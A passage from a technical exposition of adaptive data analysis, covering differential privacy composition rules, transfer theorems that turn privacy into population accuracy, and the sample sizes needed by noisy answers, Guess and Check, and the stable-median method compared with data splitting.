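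density of a on x / density of a on x′ = exp( (|a − q(x′)| − |a − q(x)|) / b ) ≤ exp( |q(x) − q(x′)| / b ) ≤ exp( 1/(nb) )

With b = 1/(nε), the last expression is e^ε, so the mechanism is (ε, 0)-differentially private. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, b is 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. A classifier's score on 10,000 photographs already varies by up to half a percentage point from one sample to another, so the added noise is hardly noticeable, but it is enough to hide the difference between 0.8700 and 0.8701.

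The *privacy loss* of the answer a is the logarithm of the density ratio. It measures how strongly the answer is evidence for x over x′. It is zero when the answer is equally likely on both samples, and large and positive when the answer is much more likely on x than on x′. Under the Laplace mechanism, the privacy loss always lies between −ε and ε.

The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ instead. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, works out its privacy loss when the answer comes from x. It follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where

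ρ = (q(x) − q(x′))² / (2σ²) ≤ 1/(2n²σ²)

The privacy loss is normally distributed and has no upper limit, so no ε works with δ = 0. But large losses are rare, and a small δ allows for them. For n = 10,000 and noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point, ρ is at most 0.00005. The loss then exceeds 0.048 with probability at most one in a million, so the answer is (0.048, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private.

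### The sum rule for a chain of steps

Let an analyst run k private algorithms on one sample, choosing each in the light of the earlier outputs. This is *adaptive composition*. Take δ = 0 for simplicity, and let step j satisfy the definition with εⱼ. The probability of a particular transcript a₁, …, aₖ is a product:

Pr[a₁, …, aₖ on x] = Pr[a₁ on x] · Pr[a₂ on x, given a₁] · … · Pr[aₖ on x, given a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

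Write the same product for a neighbouring sample x′ and divide. Once the earlier answers are fixed, the analyst chooses the next algorithm in the same way in both cases, because the analyst sees only the answers. Each factor therefore compares one algorithm on two neighbouring samples, and the ratio is at most e^εⱼ. Multiplying the ratios adds the exponents, so the whole chain is private with

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

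For continuous answers the same argument works with densities. If the steps have positive δ, those add up too.

The step that fails for post hoc generalisation works here because the definition makes no assumption about how the sample was generated. After any sequence of earlier answers, the next algorithm still adds fresh noise that cannot be predicted from the transcript.

For δ = 0, no general bound is tighter than the sum rule. Steinke shows this with k queries whose averages are all higher on x than on x′ by the maximum amount. If every noisy answer is above both averages, each step contributes its full ε, and the total is exactly kε. The sum rule has to cover this case even though it requires all k noise terms to be positive, which has probability 2^(−k), or about 1 in 10³⁰¹ for a thousand queries.

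### The √k rule

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a much better rule in 2010 by ignoring such events. Suppose each step is (ε, 0)-differentially private. The privacy loss of the transcript is the sum of the losses Z₁, …, Zₖ at the individual steps. Two facts limit how large this sum gets.

Every step is bounded, since Zⱼ lies between −ε and ε. And the average step is far smaller than ε. To see why, let p(a) and p′(a) be the probabilities of answer a on the two samples. The average loss is the sum of p(a)·ln(p(a)/p′(a)) over all answers. Exchanging the samples gives another average, which is also never negative, so the first average is at most the sum of the two:

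average loss ≤ Σ (p(a) − p′(a)) · ln( p(a)/p′(a) )

The logarithm has absolute value at most ε. The probabilities p(a) and p′(a) differ by at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller of the two, and these smaller probabilities, summed over all a, add up to at most 1. The average loss is therefore at most ε·(e^ε − 1), which is about ε² when ε is small.

For example, suppose an algorithm tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 50.025% on x and 49.975% on x′, which corresponds to ε = 0.001. Heads gives a loss of +0.001 and tails a loss of −0.001. When the data are x, the two are almost equally likely, so the average loss is only 0.0000005. Over a thousand tosses, the total loss follows a random walk with an upward drift of 0.0005 and typical random movement of about 0.03. It would reach the sum rule's value of 1.0 only if all thousand tosses landed heads.

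Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums whose later terms may depend on earlier ones, which is exactly what adaptive choices produce. Applied here, it says that the total loss exceeds k·ε·(e^ε − 1) + t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2kε²)). Set this probability equal to a small number δ′ and solve for t. The chain is then (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε·√( 2k·ln(1/δ′) ) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

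*On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) gives the theorem in this form and also covers steps with a positive δ, where the total δ is kδ + δ′.

For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the sum rule gives a total of 1.0. For the √k rule with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ′) is 13.8, the square root is 166.2, and the first term is 0.166. The second term adds 0.001, for a total of about 0.167. This bound is about one-sixth of the sum rule's, but it allows a one-in-a-million exception.

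The advantage of the √k rule grows with the length of the chain. At 10,000 steps, the sum rule gives a total of 10 and the √k rule gives 0.54. With this δ′, the √k rule gives the smaller total only after about 28 steps. Both rules are valid, so an analyst can use whichever total is smaller. To keep the total at 1 over a thousand steps, the sum rule allows ε = 0.001 for each step and the √k rule allows about 0.0058, so each answer needs only about a sixth as much noise under the √k rule.

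Gaussian noise does even better over a long chain, because its total loss can be bounded directly, without a general-purpose inequality. After k answers, that loss behaves at worst like a normal variable with mean kρ and variance 2kρ. With n = 10,000 and 1,000 answers, each with noise of standard deviation one percentage point, and again with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the total ε is about 1.6. For Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, the √k rule gives 2.6 and the sum rule gives 14.

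### Total-variation and KL stability

Bassily and colleagues also study two conditions that compare output distributions but are weaker than differential privacy. An algorithm has *total-variation stability* ε if changing one data point changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most ε. This definition drops the factor e^ε from differential privacy and keeps only the additive term. An algorithm has *KL stability* ε if its average privacy loss, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 2ε². Both conditions survive post-processing and adaptive composition.

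Average losses add up along a chain, so k steps together have an average loss of at most 2kε² = 2(√k·ε)², which means KL stability √k·ε. Total-variation stability adds up linearly, and an example shows why it can't do better in general. Suppose an algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record from the sample. Changing one record changes the output distribution by at most 1/n, so the algorithm has total-variation stability 1/n. Running it 1,000 times on 10,000 records reveals about 950 different ones. The query that equals 1 on exactly these records has a sample average of about 9.5%, but its true average is close to zero in a large, evenly spread population. Publishing a random record also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, which is why δ must be much smaller than 1/n.

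The table applies each composition rule to 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001. The last column describes the population error of a mechanism whose answers are also close to the sample averages.

| Condition | Total after k steps | Total after 1,000 steps | Error on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation stability | kε | 1.0 | small on average |
| KL stability | √k·ε | 0.032 | small on average |
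| Differential privacy, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ | about ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) | 0.167 | small with high probability |

The totals measure different things, so the smallest is not necessarily the best. A total of 1.0 for total-variation stability guarantees nothing, because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. KL stability composes well, but it controls only an average, which can be small even when occasional errors are large. If the largest error in a transcript is two percentage points on average, it could still reach 20 points in one analysis out of ten.

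Differential privacy closes this gap through δ. The transfer theorem, which turns stability into accuracy on the population, requires δ to be roughly proportional to the failure probability β that the analyst will tolerate, but ε can stay the same as β shrinks. Lowering δ increases the total ε slowly, because δ enters the √k rule only through the square root of a logarithm. In the example with 1,000 steps, lowering δ′ from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the total ε from 0.167 to 0.236.

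## From a stable answer to a true one: the transfer theorem

Differential privacy limits how much a transcript depends on any one data point, but this alone does not make the answers correct. A mechanism that answers 0.5 to every query is perfectly private but useless. A *transfer theorem* shows that if the answers are private and also close to the sample averages, then they are close to the population averages. Dwork and colleagues proved the first such theorem in the 2015 paper that started the field. Bassily and colleagues soon proved a stronger one, now the standard version.

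Suppose that a mechanism answers k adaptive queries and meets two conditions:

1. The whole transcript is (α, αβ)-differentially private, whoever the analyst is.
2. On every sample, all k answers lie within α of the sample averages, except with probability αβ.

Then, for a sample of independent draws from any population,

Pr[ |aⱼ − qⱼ(P)| ≤ C·α for every j from 1 to k ] ≥ 1 − C·β

where C is a constant that does not depend on n, k or the population. In the notation of the accuracy game, the mechanism has population accuracy (O(α), O(β)).

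Bassily and colleagues also give explicit constants. For statistical queries, a mechanism's error is at most α, except with probability β, if ε = α/64, δ = αβ/32, and its sample error is at most α/8 except with probability αβ/16. Under these constants, keeping every answer within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% probability requires ε ≈ 0.0016 and δ ≈ 0.00016. The answers must also be within 1.25 percentage points of the sample averages, except with probability 0.0003.

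The sample size n does not appear in the theorem, but a mechanism can meet both conditions only if it has enough data. For a single query, Laplace noise with ε = α has a typical size of 1/(nα). This is below α only if n is larger than 1/α², the same order of sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one fixed query.

### Swapping one data point

The first step of the proof is older than the theorem. Bassily and colleagues credit it to Frank McSherry, who had made the observation by 2008. Take an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm W that receives a sample x and outputs one statistical query q. In an adaptive analysis, W is the mechanism and the analyst run together, and q could be the analyst's last question. Then

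| E[q(x)] − E[q(P)] | ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

where E is the average over the draw of the sample and the random choices of W. The proof replaces one data point by a fresh one:

1. The sample average q(x) is the mean of q(x₁), …, q(xₙ), so it is enough to bound E[q(xᵢ)] for a single point xᵢ.
2. Draw a fresh point x′ from the population and put it in the place of xᵢ. Run W on this altered sample, but still evaluate the resulting query on the old point xᵢ. By privacy, the probability that q(xᵢ) exceeds any given threshold was at most e^ε times as large before the swap, plus δ. Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the same inequality for the expected value of q(xᵢ).
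3. After the swap, xᵢ is no longer part of the input to W. It is a draw from the population that is independent of the query, so the expected value of q(xᵢ) is now E[q(P)].
4. Therefore E[q(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε·E[q(P)] + δ. Since q(P) is at most 1, the excess is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower bound.

If the total ε is 0.01 and δ is negligible, no analyst can find a query that overfits by more than about one percentage point on average. The majority vote gained ten percentage points, which would require an ε of at least 0.095.

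This bound covers only the average error, so it allows occasional large errors, and positive and negative errors can cancel. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, turns a bound on the average size of the error into a bound on the probability of a large error. But Dwork and colleagues point out that the sample size must then grow like a power of 1/β, whereas for fixed queries it grows only like the logarithm of 1/β.

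### The monitor

Bassily and colleagues get from the average to a high probability with an imaginary algorithm called a *monitor*. Because it exists only inside the proof, it can know the population. It receives T independent samples of n points each, where T is about 1/β, and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the mechanism against the analyst separately on each sample, which produces T transcripts.
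2. Among all kT answers, it finds the one that is furthest from the true value q(P).
3. If that answer is too high, it replaces q by 1 − q and the answer a by 1 − a. The answer is now too low by the same amount.
4. It outputs the query, together with the number t of the sample that the query came from.

The monitor is as private as the mechanism. Changing one data point affects only one of the T transcripts, and the rest is post-processing because it uses the population but not the samples. The swap argument therefore applies to the monitor too, with one change. It has to allow for each possible value of t, and the bound becomes

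| E[q(x_t)] − E[q(P)] | ≤ e^ε − 1 + Tδ

where x_t is the sample numbered t. The argument adds δ once for each possible t. The part with e^ε does not grow, because it is weighted by the probability of each t, and these probabilities add up to 1. Total-variation stability has only an additive term, so under that condition the entire bound would grow with T. That is why it guarantees accuracy only on average.

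Now suppose the theorem is false for a tolerance of ten points and β = 0.05. The mechanism meets the conditions but has a more than 5% chance of giving at least one answer that is off by more than ten points. The monitor runs 20 simulations, and the chance that at least one of them contains such an answer is more than 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, the answer to the monitor's query is therefore at least 6.4 points below the truth.

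That answer is also within 1.25 points of the average on its own sample, except with probability 20 × 0.0003. If the mechanism clips its answers to lie between 0 and 1, these exceptions add at most 0.6 points to the average difference. So the true value of the monitor's query must exceed its sample average by at least 4.5 points on average. But with ε = 0.0016 and δ = 0.00016, the swap bound limits this excess to less than half a point. This contradiction proves the theorem for this case. The gap between the two bounds is wide because the published constants also cover more general kinds of query.

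The theorem requires αβ rather than just β because a failure of privacy or of sample accuracy can occur in any of the 1/β simulations. Multiplying αβ by 1/β gives α, an error the argument can tolerate.

The contradiction does not depend on the number of queries k, because the monitor searches all the answers but outputs a single query, and the swap bound holds for that query however the monitor chose it. A union bound would instead allow each query a failure probability of only β/k. A longer analysis still gives a weaker guarantee, because the privacy of the whole transcript weakens with k under the composition rules, and the largest of k noise terms grows slowly with k.

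### What the first proof required

Dwork and colleagues first bounded the chance that a single query overfits by more than a tolerance τ, then applied a union bound. To bound that chance, they compared high powers of the sample average q(x) with the same powers on fresh data. The m-th power of q(x) is an average of products of m values of q, with one product for each way of picking m points from the sample. Replacing those m points with fresh ones changes the expected product by a factor of at most e^(mε). High powers magnify large deviations, so a bound on their average implies that large deviations are rare.

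The difficulty comes from δ. The proof needs m to be about (4/τ)·ln(4/β), and a number below 1 raised to such a power is tiny. The additive δ has to be small even in comparison with that. Dwork and colleagues required ε ≤ τ/4 and

δ = (β/8)^(4/τ)

with β/k in place of β for k queries. Suppose that an analyst asks a thousand queries with a total tolerance of ten points, and reserves half of the tolerance and half of the 5% failure probability for the noise in the answers. Then δ has to be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰, whereas Bassily and colleagues need only 0.00016.

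A δ this small increases the required noise less than it might seem to, because the noise grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). At the same ε, the first proof needs about ten times as much noise. But its ln(1/δ) is proportional to 1/τ, so this disadvantage grows as the analyst asks for more precise answers.

### A second proof: drawing the sample again

The monitor's many simulations lead to large constants. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, found a proof that does without it. They ask what a reader who knows the population perfectly, but has not seen the sample, would believe about the sample after reading the transcript. By Bayes' rule, these beliefs form a probability distribution over possible samples, the *posterior*, written Q here. Let q(Q) be the sample average that this reader would expect for a query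 q. The error of an answer a then splits in a new way:

|a − q(P)| ≤ |a − q(Q)| + |q(Q) − q(P)|

Sample accuracy alone controls the first term. Suppose that, after the last answer, we replace the sample with a new one drawn from Q. The transcript and the new sample have the same joint distribution as the transcript and the old one, because Q is by definition the distribution of the sample given the transcript. The answers must therefore be as accurate on the new sample as on the old. Since the mechanism gave them before the new sample was drawn, this is possible only if they were close to q(Q).

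Suppose that the answers are within α of the sample averages except with probability β, and that in some transcript an answer lies more than α + c from q(Q). On a new sample from Q, that answer's error then exceeds α by more than c on average. No error can exceed α by more than 1, so the error on the new sample is above α with probability greater than c. Over all transcripts, errors above α have probability at most β, so transcripts of this kind have total probability at most β/c.

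Privacy controls the second term. Take δ = 0 and let z be any possible data point. Bayes' rule gives

Pr[a random sample point is z, given the transcript] / P(z) = Pr[transcript, given that this sample point is z] / Pr[transcript] ≤ e^ε

Reading the transcript thus makes no data point more than e^ε times as likely, and q(Q) is at most e^ε·q(P). The gap between them is at most e^ε − 1. With a positive δ, it is at most e^ε − 1 + 2d except with probability δ/d. Adding the two parts gives the theorem of Jung and colleagues. For any positive c and d, all k answers satisfy

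|aⱼ − qⱼ(P)| ≤ α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

except with probability β/c + δ/d. Again there is no union bound over k, because each part already covers the worst query in the transcript.

For the majority vote, the first term is zero when the mechanism returns exact averages. A reader who has seen the first thousand scores and knows that the labels are coin flips would expect the vote to score about 60% on the holdout set, even before anyone computes that score. The vote's true accuracy is 50%, so the whole excess of about 10 percentage points is in the second term.

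The table compares what the three theorems require for a thousand statistical queries, a total error of ten points and a failure probability of 5%. The figures for the first theorem use the same split of the tolerance as above, and those for the last use c = d = 0.002.

| Theorem | ε | δ | Error allowed on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | 0.0125 | 10⁻⁴⁴⁰ | 5 points |
| Bassily and colleagues | 0.0016 | 0.00016 | 1.25 points |
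| Jung and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 4 points |

In this example, the newest theorem allows an ε 32 times as large as the published constants of Bassily and colleagues allow, and tolerates about three times as much noise. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Rogers and colleagues had already tightened the older constants numerically. Jung and colleagues compared their bound with the tightened version and found that theirs still beats data splitting at much smaller sample sizes. The growth rates in k and α stay the same.

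Some slack remains in the terms β/c and δ/d. For δ = 0, Jung and colleagues can avoid dividing β by c, but the only extension to positive δ that they know of would divide δ by n, which gives a worse result overall.

### The weakest stability that suffices

The second proof uses privacy only to keep q(Q) close to q(P). Differential privacy does this by limiting how much any data point in any possible sample can affect the output, which is more than accuracy requires. Ligett and Shenfeld (2019), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, looked for a condition no stronger than necessary.

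They define the *stability loss* of a transcript as the total probability that it adds to the data points it makes more likely:

loss = Σ ( Pr[z, given the transcript] − P(z) ), summed over the points z for which the difference is positive

Here Pr[z, given the transcript] is the probability that a randomly chosen point of the sample is z. The loss equals the largest gap between q(Q) and q(P) over all statistical queries q. The query that attains this gap is 1 on the points that became more likely and 0 on the rest.

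A mechanism has *local statistical stability* (ε, δ) if, for every set S of transcripts,

Pr[S] · (average loss in S − ε) ≤ δ

Transcripts with a loss well above ε must be rare. If δ is at most ε, transcripts with a loss above 2ε have a total probability below δ/ε.

The algorithm that publishes one random record out of 10,000 is not differentially private for any δ below 1/10,000. But its stability loss is at most 1/10,000, because the output reveals only one record. Over a thousand runs the loss grows to about 9.5%, which equals the overfitting in the earlier example.

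Local statistical stability, together with accuracy on the sample, is sufficient for population accuracy. Ligett and Shenfeld prove this using a monitor, with ε of order α and δ of order α²β. The stability condition is also necessary. If a mechanism violates it, an analyst who knows the population can use the transcript to work out which data points have become more likely, then ask for their total share. The sample and population averages of that query tend to be far apart, so no answer can be close to both. This attack adds one query to the original interaction, so the result is not quite an equivalence, since guaranteeing stability over k queries requires accuracy over k + 1.

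Differential privacy implies local statistical stability, and so does compression, where a few data points determine the output. This weaker condition might allow better algorithms, but it is hard to use over a chain of steps. The losses add up along the chain only if each step is stable for every distribution over samples that the earlier answers could have produced. After a few answers, the sample no longer looks like a set of independent draws, so Encrypermute, which is safe only on independent draws, fails this requirement.

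In 2019, Ligett and Shenfeld listed adaptive composition among the strengths of their condition. Two years later, they wrote that the condition lacks natural composition guarantees and had led to no new algorithmic insights. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about its usefulness for algorithms.

### Overfitting as a covariance

Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, returned to the problem with an exact formula for the gap that stability has to control. For a data point z, let K(z) be the ratio between its probability given the transcript and its probability in the population. This ratio is the *Bayes factor*. It is above 1 for points that the transcript makes more likely and below 1 for the others. Then

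q(Q) − q(P) = Cov( q(z), K(z) )

where the covariance is over a point z drawn from the population. The proof is short. The population average of K is 1, and the population average of K·q is q(Q). The covariance is the second average minus the product of the averages of K and q, which is q(Q) − q(P).

In the formula, K measures how much information about the sample the transcript has leaked, and a query overfits only to the extent that its values rise and fall with K. Even a transcript that revealed the entire sample would do no harm if the analyst chose the next query without using it. In the majority-vote attack, the vote follows K closely, and their covariance is the ten-point excess. Differential privacy with δ = 0 keeps K between e^(−ε) and e^ε at every point, which limits overfitting for every query.

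A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so a query that hardly varies over the population can't overfit much. A query that equals 1 for one person in a thousand and 0 for everyone else has a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the score of a classifier that is right half the time. For the same spread in K, the limit on overfitting is about 16 times lower for the first query. The usual privacy bounds don't reflect this difference because they depend on the range of a query, which is 1 in both cases.

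Shenfeld and Ligett use the difference to define a new condition called *linear Bayesian indistinguishability*. It limits the effect of swapping one data point for another according to how much the queries differ on the two points. If neither of two people has a disease, swapping them doesn't change any answer about how common the disease is, so the swap adds nothing to the bound. They prove that the condition composes over adaptive steps by a rule similar to the √k rule for privacy, and that ordinary Laplace and Gaussian noise satisfy it.

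The amount of data needed then depends on the variance of the queries rather than the square of their range, although whoever sets the noise must know an upper bound on the variance. The result also covers some queries with unlimited range, such as the average of a normally distributed measurement. Differential privacy has no natural way to handle these, since a single extreme data point could move the answer by any amount.

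### In what sense the link is optimal

Bassily and colleagues describe the connection between privacy and generalisation as optimal, meaning that, apart from constants, no stronger conclusion follows from differential privacy alone. One form of their theorem involves only the choice of query, not its answer. Suppose ε is below 1/3 and δ is below ε/4. If a private algorithm outputs a statistical query, and the sample has at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε² points, then the query overfits by 18ε or more with probability less than δ/ε.

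To show that δ/ε is the right failure probability, they construct an algorithm whose failure probability is close to it. Given a sample of, say, 10,000 points from a continuous population, such as random numbers between 0 and 1, the algorithm cuts the sample into ten blocks of 1,000 and publishes each block with probability δ, independently of the others. Each data point belongs to only one block, so the algorithm is (0, δ)-differentially private. It then outputs the query that equals 1 on the published points and 0 everywhere else.

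The true average of this query is zero, but if the algorithm publishes at least one block, the sample average is at least 10%. With δ = 0.001 and ten blocks, the algorithm publishes a block about 1% of the time. In general, overfitting by α has probability about δ/α, so keeping that probability below β requires δ to be at most about αβ, which is the condition in the transfer theorem.

Optimality in this sense does not determine how much data an adaptive analysis must use, because a mechanism can be accurate without being private, as the example of publishing one record suggests. Bassily and colleagues conclude that any significant improvement on their sample sizes would require a weaker kind of stability or an entirely different approach, because private mechanisms cannot do better for the families of queries they studied.

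### Beyond averages

Many useful questions are not about the average of a function over data points. Bassily and colleagues extend the theorem to *low-sensitivity queries*, which are functions of the whole sample whose value changes by at most Δ when one data point changes. The correct answer is the function's expected value on a fresh sample of n points. A statistical query is the special case where the function is an average and Δ = 1/n.

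One example is the error rate of the best decision tree with ten nodes. Changing one photograph changes every tree's error rate by at most 1/n, so the lowest error rate also changes by at most 1/n. The answer estimates the lowest error rate that a search for the best tree would find on a new sample of the same size. That number is usually lower than any single tree's error rate on the population, because the search picks a tree that fits the sample.

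The original swap argument treats the data points one term at a time, which is impossible when the query is not a sum. The extended proof moves from the sample to a fresh one in n steps and replaces one point at each step. The query changes by at most Δ per step, and privacy keeps the average change much smaller than that. Summed over the n steps, the bound for the monitor's query is

2·(e^ε − 1 + Tδ)·Δn

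With Δ = 1/n, this is only twice the bound for statistical queries. Jung and colleagues extend their proof in a similar way.

In an *optimisation query*, the analyst submits a loss function and asks for parameters that make it small. Linear regression with bounded data and coefficients is an example. The loss is the average squared prediction error, and the answer is a list of coefficients. The theorem for numerical answers does not apply directly to a list, so both groups apply it to the list's excess loss, the amount by which its loss on a sample exceeds the lowest loss that any coefficients achieve on that sample. If the loss has sensitivity Δ, the excess loss has sensitivity at most 2Δ, so it is a low-sensitivity query. Returning the list amounts to claiming that its excess loss is near zero. If this claim is accurate on the sample and the mechanism is private, the transfer theorem implies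 that it is also accurate for the population.

An analyst can thus fit one regression and use its coefficients to choose the variables for the next. Each set of coefficients will predict new data nearly as well as the best possible set for the chosen variables. The theorem would not make the F-test in Freedman's paradox valid, because it covers the loss of the coefficients and not their statistical significance.

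Dwork and colleagues have a separate result for significance, which applies when δ = 0. Suppose that each test an analyst might run has a small probability of giving a false positive on a fresh sample. If a sufficiently private algorithm uses a sample to choose the test, the probability of a false positive on that same sample remains small. The analyst can therefore reason almost as if they had chosen the test before the data arrived. The proof uses Bayes' rule, as the resampling proof does.

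## Answering adaptive questions with noise, and what it costs in data

The transfer theorem requires the transcript to be private and the answers to be close to the sample averages. Adding noise makes the transcript more private but moves the answers further from those averages. A larger sample makes it possible to meet both requirements, because each data point has less influence on an average and less noise is needed to hide that influence. Combining the Laplace mechanism, the √k rule and the transfer theorem gives the required sample size.

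### From noise to a sample size

Suppose that a mechanism adds independent Laplace noise to each of k sample averages. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument has four steps:

1. The transfer theorem allows the whole transcript a total ε of about α.
2. By the √k rule, k answers with privacy ε₀ each have a total of about √k·ε₀, so each answer can have ε₀ ≈ α/√k.
3. The noise on each answer has scale 1/(nε₀), which is now √k/(nα).
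4. The noise must stay below α. Setting √k/(nα) ≤ α gives n ≥ √k/α².

Bassily and colleagues state the full bound as n of order √(k·log log k)·log^(3/2)(1/(αβ))/α². The earlier theorem of Dwork and colleagues led to √k/α^2.5. Even one query fixed in advance needs about 1/α² data points, so the 1/α² factor cannot be improved. The mechanism also takes little computation, since it only computes an average and draws a random number.

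With noisy answers, a hundred times as many adaptive queries require ten times as much data, rather than the hundred times as much that exact answers would require. With a million data points and a tolerance of two percentage points, nα² is 400. Ignoring constants, exact answers or data splitting then support around 400 adaptive queries, and noisy answers support around 400², or 160,000.

At the sample size in step 4, the noise is about k^(1/4) times the ordinary sampling error 1/√n, or 5.6 times for k = 1,000 queries. This fits Sorrell's observation that noise well below 1/√n does not stop the majority vote.

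Low-sensitivity queries also need about √k/α² data points. For queries that select the best of D options, the bound grows by a factor of log D. Queries that fit d parameters by minimising a convex loss need about √(dk)/α² data points.

### A thousand queries with the published constants

The constants matter a great deal. For k = 1,000 and the same targets as before, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, Bassily and colleagues require ε = 0.00156, δ = 0.000156 and noise that stays below 1.25 points except with probability 0.00031.

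For privacy, the √k rule multiplies the ε of a single answer by √(2·1,000·ln(1/δ)), which is 132, so each answer can have ε₀ = 0.0000118. For sample accuracy, a Laplace term with scale b exceeds t in absolute value with probability exp(−t/b), so a union bound over the thousand terms requires b to be at most 0.0125/15, or 0.00083. Since b = 1/(nε₀), the sample must contain about 100 million points.

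Answering with noise needs 190 times as much data as splitting the sample. Splitting gives each query a fresh part of the sample with ln(2k/β)/(2α²) = 530 points, so all thousand queries need 530,000 points.

Adding noise eventually needs less data than splitting the dataset, because its data requirement grows with √k, where k is the number of queries, while that of splitting grows with k. But each tenfold increase in the constant factor for noise multiplies the number of queries needed to break even by a hundred. With Laplace noise and these constants, the two methods break even at about 27 million queries, when both need about 28 billion data points. Gaussian noise, which has thinner tails and composes better, lowers the requirement for a thousand queries to 30 million points. It breaks even with splitting at 1.7 million queries and 1.5 billion points, still far more than most datasets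 contain.

### Better analyses of the same noise

The resampling proof of Jung and colleagues changes this comparison. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, they add up three sources of error and choose σ and δ to make the total as small as possible:

α = (largest of k noise terms) + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β

Here ε is the total privacy loss, which depends on k, n, σ and δ. For the same thousand queries, the best choice allots about 4.7 percentage points of error to the noise, 4.7 to overfitting and half a point to the last term. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points, and the required sample is about 273,000 data points, roughly half of what splitting needs. The two methods need the same sample size, about 146,000 data points, at about 310 queries.

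Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, derive an explicit bound differently. They limit the mutual information between the sample and the noisy answers, which measures how much the answers reveal about the sample on average. This limits the average squared overfitting of any query chosen based on the answers. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a bound on the probability of large overfitting, and a monitor that selects the query with the largest error extends the result to all k answers.

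Their bound gives about 200,000 points for the thousand queries and a crossing at 190 queries and 85,000 points. (The theorem as printed has half the noise term that the paper's own Gaussian tail bound implies. These figures use the full term.)

| Method, for α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 | Points for 1,000 queries | Crossing with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | 530,000 | – |
| Bassily and colleagues, Laplace noise | 100 million | 27 million queries, 28 billion points |
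| Bassily and colleagues, Gaussian noise | 30 million | 1.7 million queries, 1.5 billion points |
| Jung and colleagues, Gaussian noise | 273,000 | 310 queries, 146,000 points |
| Rogers and colleagues, Gaussian noise | 200,000 | 190 queries, 85,000 points |

The order of the last two rows depends on the confidence level, because Chebyshev's inequality is weak for rare events. When the confidence level increases from 95% to 99.5%, the bound of Rogers and colleagues rises to about 740,000 points, more than the 645,000 that splitting needs. The bound of Jung and colleagues rises only to about 340,000.

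Better proofs would not improve the error bound for this mechanism by much. Rogers and colleagues built an analyst who learns how each of k features correlates with a label and then asks the single query that overfits most, much like the majority vote. With 5,000 data points and up to 50,000 queries, this analyst caused an error within a factor of 2.5 of the limit they had proved, which corresponds to a factor of about six in data. A much larger improvement would require changing the mechanism or no longer guarding against the worst-case analyst.

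### Paying only for wrong guesses

The main proposal in the same paper, a framework called Guess and Check, keeps the guarantee against every analyst but lets the margin of error depend on what the analyst does. It divides the data into two parts. Any method, even one with no useful guarantee, can use the first part to guess an answer and a margin of error. The framework then compares the guess with the average on the second part and releases the guess if the two are close enough. Otherwise, it releases a rounded answer from the second part, and every later margin has to be a little wider.

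Rogers and colleagues tested this on sequences of up to 40,000 queries, using Gaussian noise to generate the guesses. With about 2,000 data points or more, the method answered more queries than splitting or rounding, and roughly a hundred times as many as the best worst-case bound for Gaussian noise allowed. In one run with 30,000 data points and 40,000 queries, only four checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the largest actual error.

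These results are favourable partly because the analyst rarely asked difficult adaptive queries. Those queries came only at positions that were perfect squares, so there were fewer than 200 among the 40,000. The researchers also tuned each method to this sequence. An analyst who overfitted more often would use up the second part of the data sooner. The margins would still be valid, but they could become too wide to be useful.

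### The median of many small samples

All the bounds so far need a total ε about as small as the error α. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, found a design that avoids this. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, summarises the algorithm in three steps:

1. Cut the sample into chunks of t points each.
2. For each query, compute the average on every chunk.
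3. Return an approximate median of these averages, found by a differentially private algorithm.

Changing one data point changes only one chunk, so it can shift the median by at most one place in the ordered list of averages. An approximate median is also good enough. Any value between the first and third quartiles of the distribution of averages from fresh chunks is acceptable, because it lies within two standard deviations of the truth.

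Each chunk acts as a single data point for the private algorithm, which has to estimate what share of the chunks have an average below a given value. The estimate can be wrong by nearly a quarter, and with this tolerance about √k chunks are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Each chunk has t points, so n ≈ t·√k, and t = 1/α² gives √k/α² again. Splitting would need k chunks because it uses each chunk only once, whereas here every chunk contributes to every answer.

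The error is at most 2·s/√t plus a very small rounding term, where s is the standard deviation of the query over the population. For a classifier that is wrong on 1% of photographs, s is about 0.1, so with chunks of t = 10,000 photographs the estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the true error rate. Earlier algorithms add the same noise to every query, and their error for a comparable sample is around one percentage point.

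The same method works for any number that one can estimate from t points, such as a regression coefficient. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number's possible range, whereas with ordinary noise it grows with the square of the range. The guarantee holds even for estimates with infinite variance, because quartiles always exist.

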